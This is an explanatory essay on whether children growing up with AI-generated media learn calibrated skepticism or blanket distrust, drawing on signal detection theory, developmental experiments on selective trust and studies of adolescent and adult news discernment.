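# Does Growing Up With Synthetic Media Produce Calibrated Skepticism or Blanket Distrust?

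## What separates calibrated skepticism from blanket distrust?

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that artificial intelligence has made or substantially altered. People retouched photographs long before computers, but a convincing fake used to take skill, time or money. In 2022, image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public, allowing people to turn a typed description into a picture within seconds. Tools for imitating voices and producing video followed. Children now see synthetic media early, often in the same feeds as family photographs, jokes and news.

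Nobody yet knows how growing up with synthetic media affects children's judgement. Regular contact with fakes might teach them calibrated skepticism, meaning doubt that rises and falls with the evidence, the source and how common fakes are in a given setting. It might instead teach them blanket distrust, meaning doubt that applies equally to everything, whether true or false, real or fake. The two are hard to tell apart from a single remark. A twelve-year-old who glances at a video and says "that's AI" could be showing either.

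### Authentic files and true claims

Part of the confusion comes from the word "fake", which people use for two faults that can occur independently. A file may be inauthentic, meaning it looks like a recording of an event but isn't one, or the claim that comes with the file may be false.

Both cases appeared within days of each other in January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Pictures of Maduro under guard beside an aircraft spread before any official photograph existed. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026), fact-checkers used a detector to check the pictures for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools embed in their output, and found it. The pictures were synthetic, but Maduro really was in US custody. Millions of people also saw a photograph of an American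 soldier in a car beside a hooded, handcuffed prisoner, whom the caption identified as Maduro. The photograph was real, but according to Misbar's *Fake and Misleading Images Claim to Show Venezuelan President Maduro’s Capture* (2026), it dates from 2003 and shows the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein.

Someone who used "is it AI?" as a test of truth would have made two mistakes, believing that the man in the hood was Maduro and doubting that Maduro had been arrested. Old footage caused the same problem in the following days. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced one clip of supposed celebrations in Caracas to 2024, and a clip of a supposed pro-Maduro rally to a youth event in November 2025. The Sun Malaysia's *AI and old images fuel misinformation after Maduro capture* (2026) quotes Chiara Vercellone, an analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, as saying that such material is harder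 to expose because "the visuals often approximate reality".

One picture can also support several claims at once. The AI-made arrest scenes illustrated a true headline but got the details wrong. In the photograph that President Trump later posted, Maduro wore a grey tracksuit, not the clothes in the invented scenes. A viewer who accepted "Maduro is in custody" and rejected "this is what it looked like" was right about both. Official definitions of synthetic media don't depend on whether the content is true. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* quotes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covers information that is "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI", whether or not the information is true.

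Some experiments ask people to sort real images from AI-made ones, and others ask them to sort true headlines from false ones. Neither skill nor doubt necessarily carries over from one task to the other, so findings from one kind of experiment may not apply to the other.

### Two numbers for doubt

Both kinds of experiment can use the same arithmetic, which psychologists borrowed from radar. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on the subject, traces it to a 1947 memorandum by Jess Marcum, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, on how to judge the accuracy of radar signals. An operator who reports every flicker will catch every aircraft but raise many false alarms, while one who reports only the brightest blips will raise few false alarms but miss some aircraft. Neither habit shows how well the operator can tell an aircraft from noise.

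Signal detection theory can separate calibrated skepticism from blanket distrust. It assumes that each headline gives a reader a weak or strong impression of truthfulness. True headlines make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so those of true and false headlines form overlapping bell curves. The reader accepts headlines whose impressions are above a chosen cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves is the reader's discrimination ability, written d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves is the reader's response bias, written c.

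Researchers work both out from two proportions. H is the share of true items that a person accepts, and F is the share of false items that the same person accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the person accepts false items as readily as true ones. A positive c means the person leans towards rejecting items, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting them.

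Researchers do not all use the same sign for c. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula above. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) scores a leaning towards "true" as positive, so a more doubtful group gets a lower number. The encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) uses both signs. Its prose gives a lenient participant a c of −1, while the formula for a table of examples drops the minus sign. Anyone comparing studies has to check the sign first, or they may mistake more doubt for less.

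Suppose Reader A accepts 80% of true items and 20% of false ones, while Reader B accepts 50% of true items and only 4.6% of false ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, A's d′ is about 1.68 and A's c is 0. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.046) is about −1.68, B's d′ is also about 1.68, but B's c is about 0.84. B is no better than A at recognising falsehoods. B believes far fewer of them only because B demands more before believing anything, and so also rejects half of the true items.

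*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) illustrates such a shift with an anecdote. Higham moved from Canada, where student essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark and the average is nearer 62%. Higham marked a first batch by Canadian habits, then saw the mistake and lowered the marks. The standard had changed, but the better essays were still judged better. A warning about fake news can likewise change people's standard without changing how well they tell true from false, which is one reason psychologists argue over how to score programmes that teach people to resist fake news.

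The percentage of correct answers mixes a person's ability to tell true items from false ones with their willingness to accept items as true. Wixted compares two participants in a memory test who both have a d′ of 2.0, though one is right 84% of the time and the other, who is more lenient, is right 74% of the time. The simple formulas for d′ assume two bell curves of equal width, which researchers cannot confirm from yes-or-no answers. The formulas also fail for anyone who accepts every true item or no false ones, because z has no finite value at 1 or 0, so researchers have to substitute a slightly less extreme proportion.

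### How much doubt a setting warrants

Whether Reader B is the sensible one, as people who worry mainly about gullibility would think, depends on the base rate, the share of items in a setting that are false. The table shows each reader's total mistakes per 100 items, adding the falsehoods accepted to the truths rejected.

| False items per 100 | Reader A's errors | Reader B's errors | Value of c with fewest errors | Errors at that c |
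|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | about 48 | −1.75 | about 4.5 |
| 50 | 20 | about 27 | 0 | about 20 |
| 90 | 20 | about 9 | 1.31 | about 8 |

A makes 20 errors per 100 items, whatever share of them is false, because A is equally good at judging true and false items. When 5 items in 100 are false, B rejects 47 or 48 of the 95 true ones and avoids roughly one falsehood that A would have believed. B makes fewer errors than A only when more than about two-thirds of items are false.

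The fourth column comes from a standard result, which Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, set out for any choice between two categories. For a person with a given d′, the bias that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln(share false / share true) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When true and false items are equally common the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best policy is to lean neither way. When false items are rare the logarithm is negative and the best policy is to lean towards belief. B's c of 0.84 is exactly right for a setting in which about 80% of items are false. The d′ on the bottom line matters too: the better people are at telling items apart, the less they need to lean on the base rate.

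The top row of the table deserves some suspicion. A reader who follows the formula there accepts about 82% of the false items and does barely better than someone who believes everything and makes 5 errors. Counting errors treats believing a falsehood and rejecting a truth as equally bad, and often they are not. Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a setting of c is optimal only for some stated goal. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* includes the fuller formula, which accounts for payoffs as well as base rates. In effect, it multiplies the share of false items by the harm of believing a falsehood, and the share of true items by the harm of rejecting a truth, before taking the logarithm. With 5 false items in 100, A's even-handedness is the best policy if believing a falsehood is 19 times as bad as rejecting a truth. B's doubt is the best policy if it is nearly 80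 times as bad, which may be true of a phone call in a relative's voice asking for money but is hard to believe of ordinary news.

Calibrated skepticism is therefore a d′ above zero combined with a c that rises where fakes are common or belief is dangerous, and falls where fakes are rare and little is at stake. Blanket distrust is a high c that stays the same across settings. To tell them apart, a researcher has to observe the same person in at least two settings, and many experiments offer only one. Puebla and colleagues, for instance, used 16 true and 16 false headlines, whereas most of what people encounter outside the laboratory is true. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) notes that people generally have a low threshold for accepting claims, which fits that environment. A participant who brings that habit to a half-false test will look gullible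 there without being gullible in daily life.

A single c can also hide partisan bias. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out that people set a lower bar for claims that suit their views than for those that don't. Someone with a c of −0.8 for welcome news and 0.8 for unwelcome news would average zero and look just like Reader A. They propose computing c separately for the two kinds of claim. According to the Templeton Foundation's account of related work by the same researchers, this bias leads people to disbelieve inconvenient truths more often than to believe convenient lies.

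### Confidence and cynicism

Calibrated skepticism is different from calibrated confidence, which means being sure in proportion to being right. If a person's confidence is calibrated, about 80% of the items they call 80% likely to be true turn out to be true. Confidence is how strongly someone holds a judgement, and Maniscalco and colleagues treat it as a separate decision with its own cut-offs. Someone who cannot tell true items from false ones, and who answers "fifty-fifty" for every item in a half-false set, has perfectly calibrated confidence. Another person might sort the items very well but be poorly calibrated, because they feel certain about every answer, including the wrong ones.

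Calibrated judgment also depends on the base rate of false items. An item exactly midway between the two bell curves gives no clue either way, so a well-calibrated person should think it 50% likely to be true where half of all items are false, and 95% likely where only 5% are. By that standard, B's caution in a mostly honest setting is extreme, since an item that just misses B's cut-off there still has a nearly 99% chance of being true.

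Cynicism is the belief that sources are generally dishonest or not worth checking, and it often comes with withdrawal from news. Puebla and colleagues gave 634 people, nearly all of them students at Chilean universities, a questionnaire on what they call naïve skepticism, which includes "rejecting claims simply to be skeptical". It covered two kinds of distrust, one of science and the other of government bodies and the official press. Participants who scored higher on either kind accepted more of the false COVID-19 headlines (correlations of about 0.28) and had a lower d′ (about −0.24 and −0.25). Their c was, if anything, slightly lower, so they leaned a little towards belief, unlike Reader B, who avoids falsehoods by rejecting everything. Hubeny and colleagues found a related pattern in two studies, one on politics and one on COVID-19 vaccines. People inclined to see secret plots were worse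 at telling true claims from false ones, but did not reliably accept more or fewer claims overall.

These correlations are modest, and they cannot show whether distrust damages judgement or poor judgement leads to distrust. The Chilean students were also very good at the task, accepting roughly nine in ten true headlines and one in ten false ones, which left little room for differences. Individual scores were imprecise too, as each person's c on the odd-numbered headlines correlated only 0.21 with their c on the even-numbered ones. Still, the results are enough to rule out treating cynicism and a high c as the same thing. A teenager who says that all media lie may still believe a false post from a friend. People who have stopped following the news are hard to measure for a different reason. They have no daily news judgements to measure, so their H and F have to come from a test that bears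 little relation to their habits.

### What "growing up with" means

If growing up with synthetic media produces either outcome, that is a cohort effect, a lasting difference between people due to when they were born. A twenty-year-old and a sixty-year-old can also differ because of age or period effects. Age effects come from development and experience, so today's twenty-year-olds will show them too as they get older. Period effects come from the year of measurement and affect everyone alive at the time. The arrival of realistic AI images had a period effect, since grandparents first saw them in the same months as their grandchildren. For there to be a cohort effect as well, seeing fakes in childhood must have a lasting effect that seeing them at forty does not.

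One survey of different ages cannot detect such a mark. In a 2026 survey, everyone aged 20 was born around 2006 and everyone aged 60 around 1966, so any difference between the groups could come from their ages or their birth years. The experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled have this problem. They cover 11,561 American participants aged 18 to 88, and the paper contrasts "digital natives" with older adults who came to the digital world late in life. The older participants have had more years to learn about the world, but they also grew up in a different period. The pooled data include no children, and even the youngest participants were at least in their mid-teens in 2022.

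Repeating the survey helps, but it cannot fully separate the effects of age, calendar year and birth year, because birth year always equals calendar year minus age. Suppose that distrust rises by some amount with each year of age, by another with each calendar year, and by a third with each later year of birth. Adding any number t to the age and birth-year amounts and subtracting t from the calendar-year amount leaves every prediction the same, since t × (age − year + birth year) is always zero. Researchers therefore cannot choose between these accounts from the data alone. They need an outside assumption, for example that a certain kind of trust does not change with age after 30. Departures from a steady trend are easier to identify, so a sudden break among people born after a certain year would be informative.

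There is no direct evidence on adults who grew up with realistic synthetic media, and a generational break in judgement could not be visible yet. A child who was 8 when image generators spread in 2022 is about 12 in 2026 and will turn 25 in 2039. Researchers will have to wait until then to compare that person's judgement with that of earlier generations at 25, and they will need the same kind of test for both.

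The existing evidence is indirect. Developmental psychologists have tested whether small children trust less after meeting unreliable people or places, which bears on the mechanism, but a laboratory session is very different from a childhood. Other researchers compare how well age groups judge headlines or spot AI-made pictures, which makes it hard to separate the effects of age and cohort. Experiments that expose people to fakes and then measure their belief in genuine material can establish cause and effect, but mostly over minutes or days. Trials of warnings, games and school lessons show the effects of deliberate teaching, which may differ from what a child learns alone. Surveys that put the same questions to successive groups of teenagers hold age constant, so they come closest to testing the cohort claim. But survey questions about trust yield neither H nor F, so they can't show whether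 that trust is well placed.

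## Do children adjust their doubt to how reliable their surroundings are?

Contact with fakes can teach calibrated skepticism only if children notice how often the material around them is wrong and ask for more evidence where errors are common. Psychologists have tested whether small children do this, starting with people rather than media. These experiments studied selective trust, which means believing some people more readily than others based on their past behavior.

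### Whom young children believe

Young children tend to believe what people tell them. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, review earlier work in which preschoolers saw evidence that contradicted a statement, yet rarely looked for more evidence and struggled to disregard the statement. But they do not trust everyone equally. In a typical experiment, two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other wrongly, and then disagree about an object the child has never seen. Four-year-olds tend to side with the person who was right earlier. They also respond to degrees of accuracy, for instance when one person is wrong 20% of the time and another 80%.

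Psychologists disagree about how much a source's past accuracy drives such choices. Recent work had suggested that people may follow simpler rules that have little to do with accuracy. For *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* (2020), Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues therefore gave 114 primary-school children and 57 undergraduates conflicting information from a teacher and from the internet.

These experiments also have two limits as evidence about screens. A child who picks one of two informants shows which one they trust more, but not how much they doubt either. And a feed mixes posts from many accounts, often with claims nobody can trace to a person, so a child has no single informant whose record they could follow. Orticio and colleagues designed their experiments with both problems in mind.

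### Twenty aliens in sunglasses

In the first study, 60 children aged 4 to 6 played a touchscreen game in which they judged twelve statements about animals in an e-book, tapping a green button for "right" and a red one for "wrong". Half of the children heard only true statements. The other half heard four that were plainly false, such as the claim that zebras have red and green stripes. The pictures beside the statements were always accurate, so even a child who knew nothing about zebras could see the mistake.

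The next chapter introduced zorpies, an invented alien species, and the claim that all of them have exactly three eyes under their glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark sunglasses. Each child tapped one to remove its glasses, then could check others for as long as they liked before accepting or rejecting the claim. Every zorpie had three eyes.

Children who had heard only true animal facts checked 2.17 zorpies on average, compared with 6.63 for those who had also heard false claims. These averages exaggerate the typical difference because some of the children who had heard false claims checked all or nearly all 20 zorpies, while the rest checked eight or fewer. An estimate that extreme values barely affect puts the typical shift at about one extra zorpie. The difference remained when the researchers counted anyone who had checked more than eight as having checked eight.

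The second study tested whether children respond to the amount of falsehood or only to its presence. Orticio and colleagues divided 62 children aged 4 to 7 into five groups, in which 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of ten statements about animals were false. This time the statements appeared as separate search results, each in a different voice, so children could not conclude that one speaker was unreliable. Children checked more when a larger share of the statements was false. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 12 or 13 children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to about twice the measured effect. Older children, especially the 7-year-olds, adjusted more than younger ones, although the first study had found no such trend between ages 4 and 6.

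Because the claim about the zorpies was true, neither study could show whether extra checking catches a falsehood. The researchers therefore simulated false versions of the claim. They kept the number of zorpies each child in the first study had checked, but made 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the 20 zorpies exceptions. They ran 100,000 simulations at each level and counted how often the child would have found an exception. The chances are the same as for drawing cards without putting them back. If two of the 20 zorpies are exceptions, a child who checks two finds at least one exception about 20% of the time, and a child who checks seven finds one about 59% of the time. If eight are exceptions, the figures are 65% and 99%.

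At every level, children who had heard falsehoods were more likely to find an exception, which is mathematically guaranteed for anyone who looks at more zorpies. The simulation does not test whether a real 5-year-old who found a two-eyed zorpie would then reject the claim.

### What the extra checking shows

Checking a claim is a better response to an unreliable setting than raising c, which leads people to reject more true claims along with the false ones. Checking can raise d′ because it provides more evidence. Most of the children who heard falsehoods checked, and nearly all of them went on to accept the true claim.

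But checking was unusually attractive in the game because it took one tap and carried no penalty, and the zorpies never lied. Someone checking a video online has to know where to look and how much to trust what they find. Orticio and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and suggest that adults put more effort into teaching children where to find evidence than into making them more doubtful.

The test also had only one claim, and it was true, so children had no false claim to accept and d′ cannot be calculated. The study could still reveal wrongful rejection. Orticio and colleagues write that the children showed no sign of immediately discarding true claims. Yet four children in the second study rejected the claim about the zorpies after seeing at least one with three eyes. Three of them were in the 80% group and one was in the 60% group. If the four rejections had fallen at random among the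 62 children, all four would have landed in those two groups only about 2% of the time. This calculation groups the children after the fact, and four cases are too few to support much. Still, the only hint of blanket distrust in the second study comes from the settings where most statements were false.

Even in the least reliable groups, many children looked at only a few zorpies. The researchers speculate that some of these children were highly skeptical but doubted that looking under the glasses would tell them anything reliable. If so, a low count can mean either trust in the claim or distrust of both the claim and the evidence, and the average understates how much doubt the falsehoods produced. Distrusting the evidence as well resembles cynicism, since a person who thinks the evidence is rigged has no reason to check it.

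It is also unclear how far the doubt spread. The children carried it from animals to aliens within a few minutes, on the same device and with the same adult beside them, so Orticio and colleagues cannot say whether they doubted the e-book, the touchscreen or the experimenter. Preschoolers can judge a particular computer by its past accuracy, and they tend to blame the device for its errors, not the person using it. This suggests that the children's doubt may stay fairly local. But if a child saw zebras with green stripes in a game and then doubted a reliable teacher the next day, the same carry-over would count as blanket distrust. Each child saw only one setting, so the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

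The paper's advice to parents goes further than its evidence. Children checked least when everything they had heard was true, so the researchers argue that wholly sanitised platforms may leave children too trusting. But checking less was sensible in the experiment because the source was reliable. The experiment did not test whether children who had spent years on a curated platform would fail to adjust once they left it. The researchers also cite evidence that showing adults blatant falsehoods protects them against subtler ones, but note that later attempts to replicate this found no effect.

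### Fakes that children cannot recognise

Orticio and colleagues call the errors in their game "maximally detectable", and expect that errors children cannot detect would leave their doubt unchanged. Simple arithmetic shows why. Let b be the base rate of fakes, and let H and F again be the shares of genuine and fake items that a child accepts. The items that seem fake to the child are the fakes they recognise, b(1 − F), plus the genuine items they wrongly reject, (1 − b)(1 − H). Adding these together gives

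share that seems fake = (1 − H) + b(H − F)

The base rate of fakes affects the child's impression of a setting only through H − F. If a child accepts fakes as readily as genuine items, H equals F, and the setting seems equally reliable whether 5% or 90% of its items are fake. Such a child cannot learn from experience alone how much to doubt a setting.

In the second zorpie study, children judged about 92% of the animal statements correctly. If they were equally accurate on true and false statements, H − F was about 0.85. When the share of falsehoods rose from 20% to 60%, the share of statements that seemed false to them would then have risen by about 34 percentage points, so they had something to adjust to.

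AI-made material is much harder for children to recognise. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 short texts, photographs of objects, artworks and faces. They asked the children whether each came from a human teacher or an AI, and told them that exactly half came from each. The children were right 49% of the time, and a comparison group of adults 59%. Because half the items were AI-made, the children's 49% accuracy means that H − F was about −0.02. Raising the share of AI-made items from 20% to 60% would have changed the share that seemed AI-made to the children by less than one percentage point, compared with an increase of about seven points for the adults.

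The children did worst on faces, at 43%, which is reliably below chance. Their d′ was slightly negative, which means they judged AI-made items to be human a little more often than human-made ones. The paper treats this as a bias towards seeing things as human, but such a bias would show up in c.

Children whose parents reported more technology use at home were worse at the task, with a correlation of −0.52. Langer and colleagues suggest that heavy users may see so much AI-made content that it looks normal to them, or that they may be used to polished output from recent models and so failed to recognise the flawed output of the older generators in the test. If the second explanation is right, heavy users might do better on newer material. The sample was small and mostly from well-off families, and hours on a tablet are a rough measure of contact with fakes. Still, the result does not support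 the idea that children learn to tell real from fake simply by spending time on screens.

A parent can tell a child that many pictures online are now AI-made, which gives the child a base rate they could not have worked out alone. But a child who believes the warning and still cannot tell AI-made pictures from real ones can only doubt them all equally.

Synthetic media also weaken the kind of evidence used in the zorpie game. The researchers deliberately kept the animal pictures accurate so that children would trust what they saw under the glasses. Online, the picture a child uses to check a claim may itself be fake. A few children perhaps distrusted the zorpies, which was a mistake in the game but would sometimes be justified in a feed.

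Children who recognise an error do not always trust the source less. *Trust issues* (Brown and Gummerum, 2025) describes an experiment in which Einav and colleagues gave 8- to 10-year-olds pairs of printed webpages, one accurate and one with errors. The children favoured the accurate page when the other contained spelling mistakes, but not when it contained factual mistakes or exaggerations, even if they had correctly identified the inaccurate page. Only 16 of the 48 children said they had considered the text's overall accuracy. Spelling is a poor guide to the accuracy of machine-written text, which is usually well spelled whether or not it is true.

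Brown and Gummerum repeated the task online with 375 adolescents, using pages about octopus intelligence and antibiotic resistance. After each pair of pages, participants answered four questions on which the pages disagreed, so someone choosing at random would draw on the accurate page twice on average. Those aged 16 to 20 did somewhat better when the errors were factual, averaging 2.36, or 2.58 if they had first practised judging headlines. Those aged 11 to 16 did not reliably beat chance with either kind of error. When then asked to click on the factual errors, about half of the younger group found none. Participants who found more errors had relied more on the accurate page, but this correlation doesn't show that noticing the errors changed their choices. The older group also included many undergraduates, so schooling or selection may explain part of the age difference.

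### Adolescents and the news

Ordinary false headlines are harder to recognise as false than a claim that zebras have green stripes. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Why Children Are Susceptible to Online Misinformation* (2024) reports that many American middle schoolers cannot identify a website about the "Pacific Northwest Tree Octopus" as a hoax, and that high-school students tend to judge a source by what it has posted about itself.

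Lemaire, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection*, asked 432 adolescents aged 11 to 14 and 132 young adults, aged 27 on average, to rate the accuracy of 56 headlines from 1 to 4. Half were true headlines from mainstream outlets, and half were false headlines that fact-checkers had identified. The researchers replaced the original sources so that trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets appeared equally often with true and false headlines, which meant the outlet's name gave no clue to a headline's accuracy.

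The 11-year-olds did not reliably rate the true headlines above the false ones. Every age group from 12 upwards did, and the gap widened steadily with age. The gap is a difference between average ratings, the kind of score that Higham and colleagues criticise, and it doesn't measure c separately. Still, the 11-year-olds' ratings suggest that a child of that age who scrolls through a mixture of true and false headlines gets little information about the proportion of each.

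Lemaire and colleagues also tested reasoning with short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 euros together, and the bat costs 100 euros more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 euros, but it costs 5. Scores on these puzzles statistically accounted for about 29% of the link between age and discernment. They accounted for about 70% of the link between age and ratings of false headlines, but made no reliable contribution for true headlines. Better reasoning may therefore help adolescents reject false headlines, while recognising true ones may depend more on what they know about the world. The evidence is limited because the test had only two such puzzles and the researchers measured everyone once. Everyone also saw the same headlines, so adults may have scored higher partly because they know more.

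The participants had seen half of the headlines earlier in the session, when they rated how interesting they were. At every age, they judged those headlines more accurate than new ones. The effect was slightly larger for false headlines and no smaller among better reasoners. Unrecognised fakes may therefore not only fail to raise a child's doubt but also make their claims seem truer with each further sighting.

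### How one error should change a belief

Ma, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the impact of misinformation on adolescents*, propose a Bayesian framework for how adolescents revise their beliefs on social media. They set out a research agenda but do not test the framework. Bayesian models represent a belief as a probability. To update it, they multiply the odds that a claim is true by how much more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

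In an invented example, a 14-year-old has to judge a claim and its source at once. She sees an account post that a popular drink has been recalled. Before seeing the post, she would have given the recall a 50% chance of being real. She does not know the account and thinks it equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful account would post the claim with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. A careless one would post it with a probability of 0.5 either way.

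Allowing for both kinds of account, the probability that she would see the post is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it is false. Her odds were even, so they become 0.7 to 0.3, and she now thinks the recall is 70% likely.

Then she learns that there was no recall. A careful account would have had a 10% chance of making this mistake and a careless one a 50% chance, so the odds that the account is careful fall from even to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. When the account posts another claim that she thinks is as likely to be true as false, she repeats the first calculation with 17% in place of 50%, and gives the claim only a 57% chance of being true. The table shows this case and others.

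| What she learns about the first claim | Chance that the account is careful | Belief in its next claim |
|---|---|---|
| It was false | 17% | 57% |
| It was true | 64% | 76% |
| Nothing | 50% | 70% |
| Nothing, and the claim had seemed 80% likely from the start | 60% | 74% |

In the third row, she doesn't detect the fake, so her doubt doesn't change. The fourth row is worse because an uncorrected false claim that fits what she already believes makes the account look more reliable.

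Readers also have to judge whether other people's posts are independent. If three unfamiliar accounts had each reported the recall independently, multiplying the odds once for each report would have raised her belief to 93%. If all three had copied one video, she would have had only one piece of evidence and should have stayed at 70%. Leiden University's *How adolescents can become resilient to digital misinformation*, a summary of the paper by Ma and colleagues, describes adolescents as especially attentive to friends and influencers and inclined to trust what they see repeatedly. Someone who trusts a claim because it is repeated can make the mistake of counting copies as independent reports.

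Her decision also depends on what is at stake. Ma's CoDe Lab at Leiden uses models that combine a person's beliefs with utilities, the values the person attaches to different outcomes. If the girl thinks that acting on a false claim is twice as bad as ignoring a true one, she should act only when her belief is above two-thirds. She would act at 70% but not at 57%, so one recognised error is enough to change how she treats that account.

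In this model she doubts the account that misled her, and a record of accurate posts would restore her trust in it. She would reach blanket distrust only if she counted the error against every source. The Leiden summary recommends building trust in journalism instead of general skepticism, which fits the model, because a person who knows which sources are careful can doubt the others and still have sources to rely on.

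This learning depends on adolescents receiving corrections and accepting them. *The role of theory of mind, group norms and intentionality* reports that adolescents who were worse at working out what other people think were more likely to believe a claim even after being told that it was definitely false. Lin, Zhang and Xie (2026), in *From initial acceptance to reflective adjustment*, interviewed ten Taiwanese adolescents aged 13 to 18, who often moved from accepting a message to doubting it, checking it and changing their habits. But the interviewers asked each of them to recall a message that had turned out to be false, so the interviews left out any fakes they never recognized.

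## Who judges news better, and who shares more of what is false?

Lemaire and colleagues found that adults tell true headlines from false ones better than adolescents do. The improvement seems to continue through adult life, because older adults do better than younger ones on most such tests. This suggests that contact with unreliable material is not enough to teach good judgement, since people in their twenties have spent a larger share of their lives online than people in their sixties. But older Americans have shared more links to fake-news sites than younger ones, at least on Facebook and Twitter. This section therefore treats judging and sharing separately, starting with how adults in general judge news.

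### How well adults judge headlines

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Fact-checking websites had debunked most of the false items. People rated the true items higher by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. (This measure is Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings, which is not the same as d′.) Of the 42,074 participants whose individual ratings were available, about 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news on average.

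Pfänder and Altay also compared how much people doubted true news with how much they believed false news. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), before any weighting of the studies, true items averaged 0.60 and false ones 0.36, so people erred more by doubting true news (0.40) than by believing false news (0.36). In the weighted analysis, this lean towards doubt was small, at 0.32 standard deviations. About 59% of participants leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief.

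Sultan and colleagues pooled 31 American experiments and found no overall lean toward belief or doubt. Participants correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones. This is probably not because Americans are less doubtful than other people, since Pfänder and Altay found almost the same lean toward doubt in American samples as elsewhere.

The answer scale explains more. Someone who rates every true headline 3 out of 4 and every false one 1 out of 4 makes errors only on true news and so looks skeptical. If the only possible answers are "true" and "false", the same person makes no errors. Sultan and colleagues analysed answers as "true" or "false". Pfänder and Altay found a lean towards doubt of 0.51 in studies with four-point scales, 0.22 in those with two options and close to zero in those with seven-point scales. They conclude that the lean comes partly from wrong answers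 and partly from people being unsure about true news.

*Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, by Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, need not contradict this, because the same people can do well under every form of question while the average answer still shifts towards belief or doubt.

The lean towards doubt also varied with the type of headline. It was 0.23 for plain headlines, 0.45 for headlines with a picture, and 0.56 for headlines with a picture and an introductory sentence, as on social media. People leaned towards doubt by 0.58 for news that went against their politics, and did not reliably lean either way for news that suited their politics. A study's average therefore depends partly on its mix of welcome and unwelcome news. Sultan and colleagues left out Independents, a large group of American voters for whom the distinction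 between welcome and unwelcome news is less clear.

Three papers in Pfänder and Altay's review avoided hand-picked headlines by collecting them automatically from media outlets as they appeared. In those studies, all American, people were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief. Sultan and colleagues also found that experiments varied widely, some leaning towards "true" and others towards "false", and suggest that headline selection may be one reason. Most of these comparisons are between different studies, so they cannot prove what causes the difference. Still, the evidence gives no normal level of adult doubt for judging whether young people are too trusting or too suspicious. It does support comparing age groups that judged the same headlines.

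### Older adults do better

In the American data, one of the clearer patterns is that older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones (a coefficient of 0.38, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.47) and more likely to answer "false" (−0.19, where negative numbers mean more doubt). Both d′ and c, as defined in the first section, therefore rise with age. Older adults were better at recognising false headlines than true ones, and their scores on both reflect this extra doubt as well as better judgement.

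Young adults in these experiments therefore did not show blanket distrust. They were more inclined than older adults to believe the news they saw, and worse at telling true from false. Formal education had no credible effect on that ability, so older people's advantage is unlikely to come simply from years of schooling. Education was associated with a slight bias towards answering "true". Sultan and colleagues suggest that older people's advantage may come from accumulated knowledge, a larger vocabulary, more interest in news, or better use of clues such as the source.

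Who takes part may also matter. People recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had much higher discrimination ability than those recruited through another service, Lucid (coefficient 0.6). Which older adults take part could also make a difference, and Sultan and colleagues warn that those who take online studies may have better digital skills than most people their age.

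Other research mostly agrees that young people are more likely to believe false information. The review *Belief in False Information* (2026) lists seven studies that link such belief to youth, one that links it to old age and three that find no effect of age. This count gives small and large studies equal weight.

### The Misinformation Susceptibility Test

Studies that use different headlines are hard to compare, so *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a standard test in which participants label 10 real and 10 fake headlines as "real" or "fake". The fake headlines are themselves synthetic media. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*, an early GPT language model wrote thousands of them, and a committee of experts helped narrow the list. The real ones came from the Pew Research Center,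 Gallup, the Associated Press and Reuters.

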